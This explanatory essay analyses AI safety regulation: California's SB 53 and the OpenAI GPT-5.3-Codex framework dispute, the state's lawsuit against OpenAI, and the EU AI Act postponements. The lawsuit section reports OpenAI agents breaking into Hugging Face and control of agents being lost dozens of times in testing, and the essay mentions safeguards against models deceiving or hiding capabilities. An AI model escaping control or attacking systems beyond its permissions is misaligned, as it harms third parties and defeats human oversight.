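Suppose that adding a missing safeguard would delay a new model by one day, costing Anthropic 1 percent of that day's revenue. Skipping the safeguard would then save the company about $1.85 million (D in the formula D < p × S), which is more than the penalty (S) even if the fine were certain (p = 1).

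The total fine could be larger because a company can commit several violations, and a public finding that it broke a safety law would also hurt its reputation. Even so, fines alone are unlikely to persuade a leading developer to hold back a valuable model.

### Who published on time

California doesn't seem to have published a list of the companies that met the January deadline. The best evidence is METR's comparison from December 2025, which found frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They include the American developers most likely to be covered by the law, so the largest American developers probably all had a framework on time. IBM and Samsung had none, but they probably hadn't trained a model large enough for the law to apply.

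Having a framework doesn't show that a developer meets every requirement of SB 53. Most of these frameworks were written for the Seoul commitments or earlier, so their existence doesn't show that the law changed much. According to a California Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, while two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. A developer that already had a framework had little to lose from a duty to publish one, and something to gain if its rivals had to do the same.

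The duty to follow the framework was new, however, and a dispute over it began about five weeks later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

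OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

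The Midas Project doubted that the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world in tests of how long a task an AI can complete alone. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

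OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work for long without human help has fewer chances to escape control, and safeguards against that may matter less for it. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The 1972 missile treaty was ambiguous because rival governments had to agree on its words, whereas OpenAI wrote its framework alone and could have amended it at any time. SB 53 would have given the company 30 days after an amendment to publish its reasons. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and it would make sense to read OpenAI's framework in a similar way.

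The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or fine seems to have followed in the ten months since. Officials may have looked into the complaint and agreed with OpenAI, or they may still be investigating. Other developers can't tell which, so to them the case looks much like an unexplained waiver.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its own choosing, be honest about it and change it when necessary. If he is right about OpenAI, the case suggests that companies can fail to meet even minimal obligations when a release is at stake. But if OpenAI is right, its framework was too unclear for lawyers and safety researchers to tell what it required.

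### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state responded much more forcefully to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

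SB 53 is not one of the laws listed at the head of the suit. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older ones:

- Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices
- Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community

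SB 53 is in a separate part of the business code, starting at section 22757.10 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The complaint's opening paragraphs don't mention it either. But a section 17200 claim can be based on a violation of another law, so the list of statutes alone doesn't exclude SB 53 from the case.

Some of the allegations come close to what SB 53 forbids. The state claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how safely it tested its models. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. The state also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is right, very few of these incidents can have become public. The complaint's opening does not explain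 what counts as a loss of control, so they may not all have been serious.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these accusations.

The older laws give the state a stronger remedy than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. The state is asking for an injunction and for "abatement", a court order to remove the nuisance. Either could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, and a delay to testing could cost the company far more than the fine. Fines under section 17200 are only $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted one violation for each customer, and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

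A developer might conclude from these two cases that it would be sued over a spectacular attack on another company but would face no visible response to a disputed breach of its own framework. That would make SB 53's duty to follow a framework fairly weak. The suit may still change this, especially if the court finds that the public was entitled to rely on OpenAI's published safety promises.

### Europe's late standards and guidance

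The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages over three years. The longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, decides on credit or guides a surgical robot. Providers of these systems must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system.

Public bodies had deadlines too, and they missed them:

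| What public bodies had to provide | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | Late, with work running into 2026 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025 |
| National authorities to supervise companies | 2 August 2025 | Late in many countries |
| Guidance on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Late |

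The standards mattered most. The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would tell a company how to measure it. Companies don't have to use the standards, but regulators presume that any company using them has complied. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to write them, and company employees sit on many of the drafting committees.

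The delay in setting up national authorities caused a separate problem. Some high-risk products need a certificate from an outside body, and a national authority must first approve that body. A company in a country without an authority could have a finished product but no approved body in its own country to certify it.

The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can meet their duties under the act. It came out 69 days late, only 23 days before those duties began on 2 August 2025, but in this case the EU kept the date. The act already delayed enforcement by a year, so companies had a legal duty from 2025 but faced no fines until August 2026. Keeping the date while fines were delayed was a sensible way to handle late guidance, although it is easier with a few dozen large developers than with thousands of companies that sell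 high-risk systems.

### What moved and what kept its date

The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than a set date for each group of duties. The European Parliament and the member governments chose fixed dates instead. This gave companies more certainty, but the duties are due to start on those dates even if the standards aren't ready.

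Negotiators reached a deal only on 7 May 2026, after months of deadlock, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the August date was still the law, and a careful company had to keep preparing for it.

The changes below come from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

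| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
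| The eight original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay was therefore 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products. For frontier developers, the postponement matters less than the dates that stayed the same. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can now demand information about their models, test them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue four times that of Anthropic's latest quarter, the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.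 The office has had these powers for only four months, and it is unclear how strictly it will use them.

The regulation also gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems, including the right to inspect a company's premises. During an investigation, a company can offer to fix a problem, and the office can make that offer legally binding. A company that breaks its promise can face a fine, or payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue for each day of delay. For a company with revenue of $68 billion a year, that is about $9 million a day. The office must publish these decisions and name the company. A binding offer is close to a conditional extension, except that a regulator has to accept the terms.

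### The effect on systems already sold

The new dates can exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its maker later changes the design significantly. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the lawmakers' stated reasons, explains that a company that sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

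A company that sells its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 could still sell the same program in 2030 without ever complying, as long as the design stayed the same. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must make older high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030.

The rule gives companies a reason to launch products shortly before the deadline, much as Russian factories raised CFC production before their closing date. The effect may be smaller for AI, since companies update software often and a major update ends the protection. But the rule also rewards companies for not improving a system's design, even in ways that would make it safer.

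### Was the postponement justified?

Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by citing the lateness of public bodies. They said missing standards and authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected and would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the August 2026 date. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* describes the aim as having the standards and support in place before enforcement begins.

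This is a strong argument for products that need an outside certificate. If no approved body exists to issue one, a company can't comply, and a fine would punish it for a government's failure. It is also reasonable to worry that 27 countries without common standards would interpret the same vague duty differently. A company might then pay for one set of tests in 2026 and another once the standards were ready.

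The lack of standards is a weaker argument for delaying the rest of the high-risk duties. Companies could have kept records, assigned people to oversee a system and written down its known risks without them. The lawmakers describe higher costs and practical difficulties, but they don't say that compliance was impossible. They could have kept the date for these simpler duties, or kept it for all the duties and delayed only the fines, as the original act did for general-purpose models.

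Critics can also point to lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but less than five months later the Commission proposed one. Lobbying doesn't fully explain the decision, since the companies got less time than they wanted and the standards were late. But a company deciding whether to prepare for the next European deadline has good reason to be somewhat skeptical when officials say the date is firm.

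The delay's cost to companies that prepared on time depends on what they had bought. At 3 percent interest, spending €1 million 16 months earlier than necessary costs about €40,000, which is a small loss. A company loses much more if its rivals spend those 16 months selling cheaper products that haven't gone through the same checks. Some of the early work will keep its value, because customers may prefer a tested system and the duties will still take effect eventually.

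The delay was probably right for products that nobody could certify and too broad for everything else. Its biggest fault is that companies had to give nothing in return, whereas the American railways had to set yearly targets for their blanket extension. A European company that had done no work by July 2026 received the same extra time as one that was nearly ready, and neither has to report anything before the new date. Lawmakers could have asked each provider for a short public plan, though checking thousands of plans would have required the national authorities that were missing.

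Most of the new intermediate deadlines fall on the European Commission. It must publish guidelines on applying the rules to regulated products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. The lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have its support measures ready "in due time", but they set no consequence if it doesn't. If the Commission is late again, companies could ask for another postponement using the argument that succeeded in 2026.
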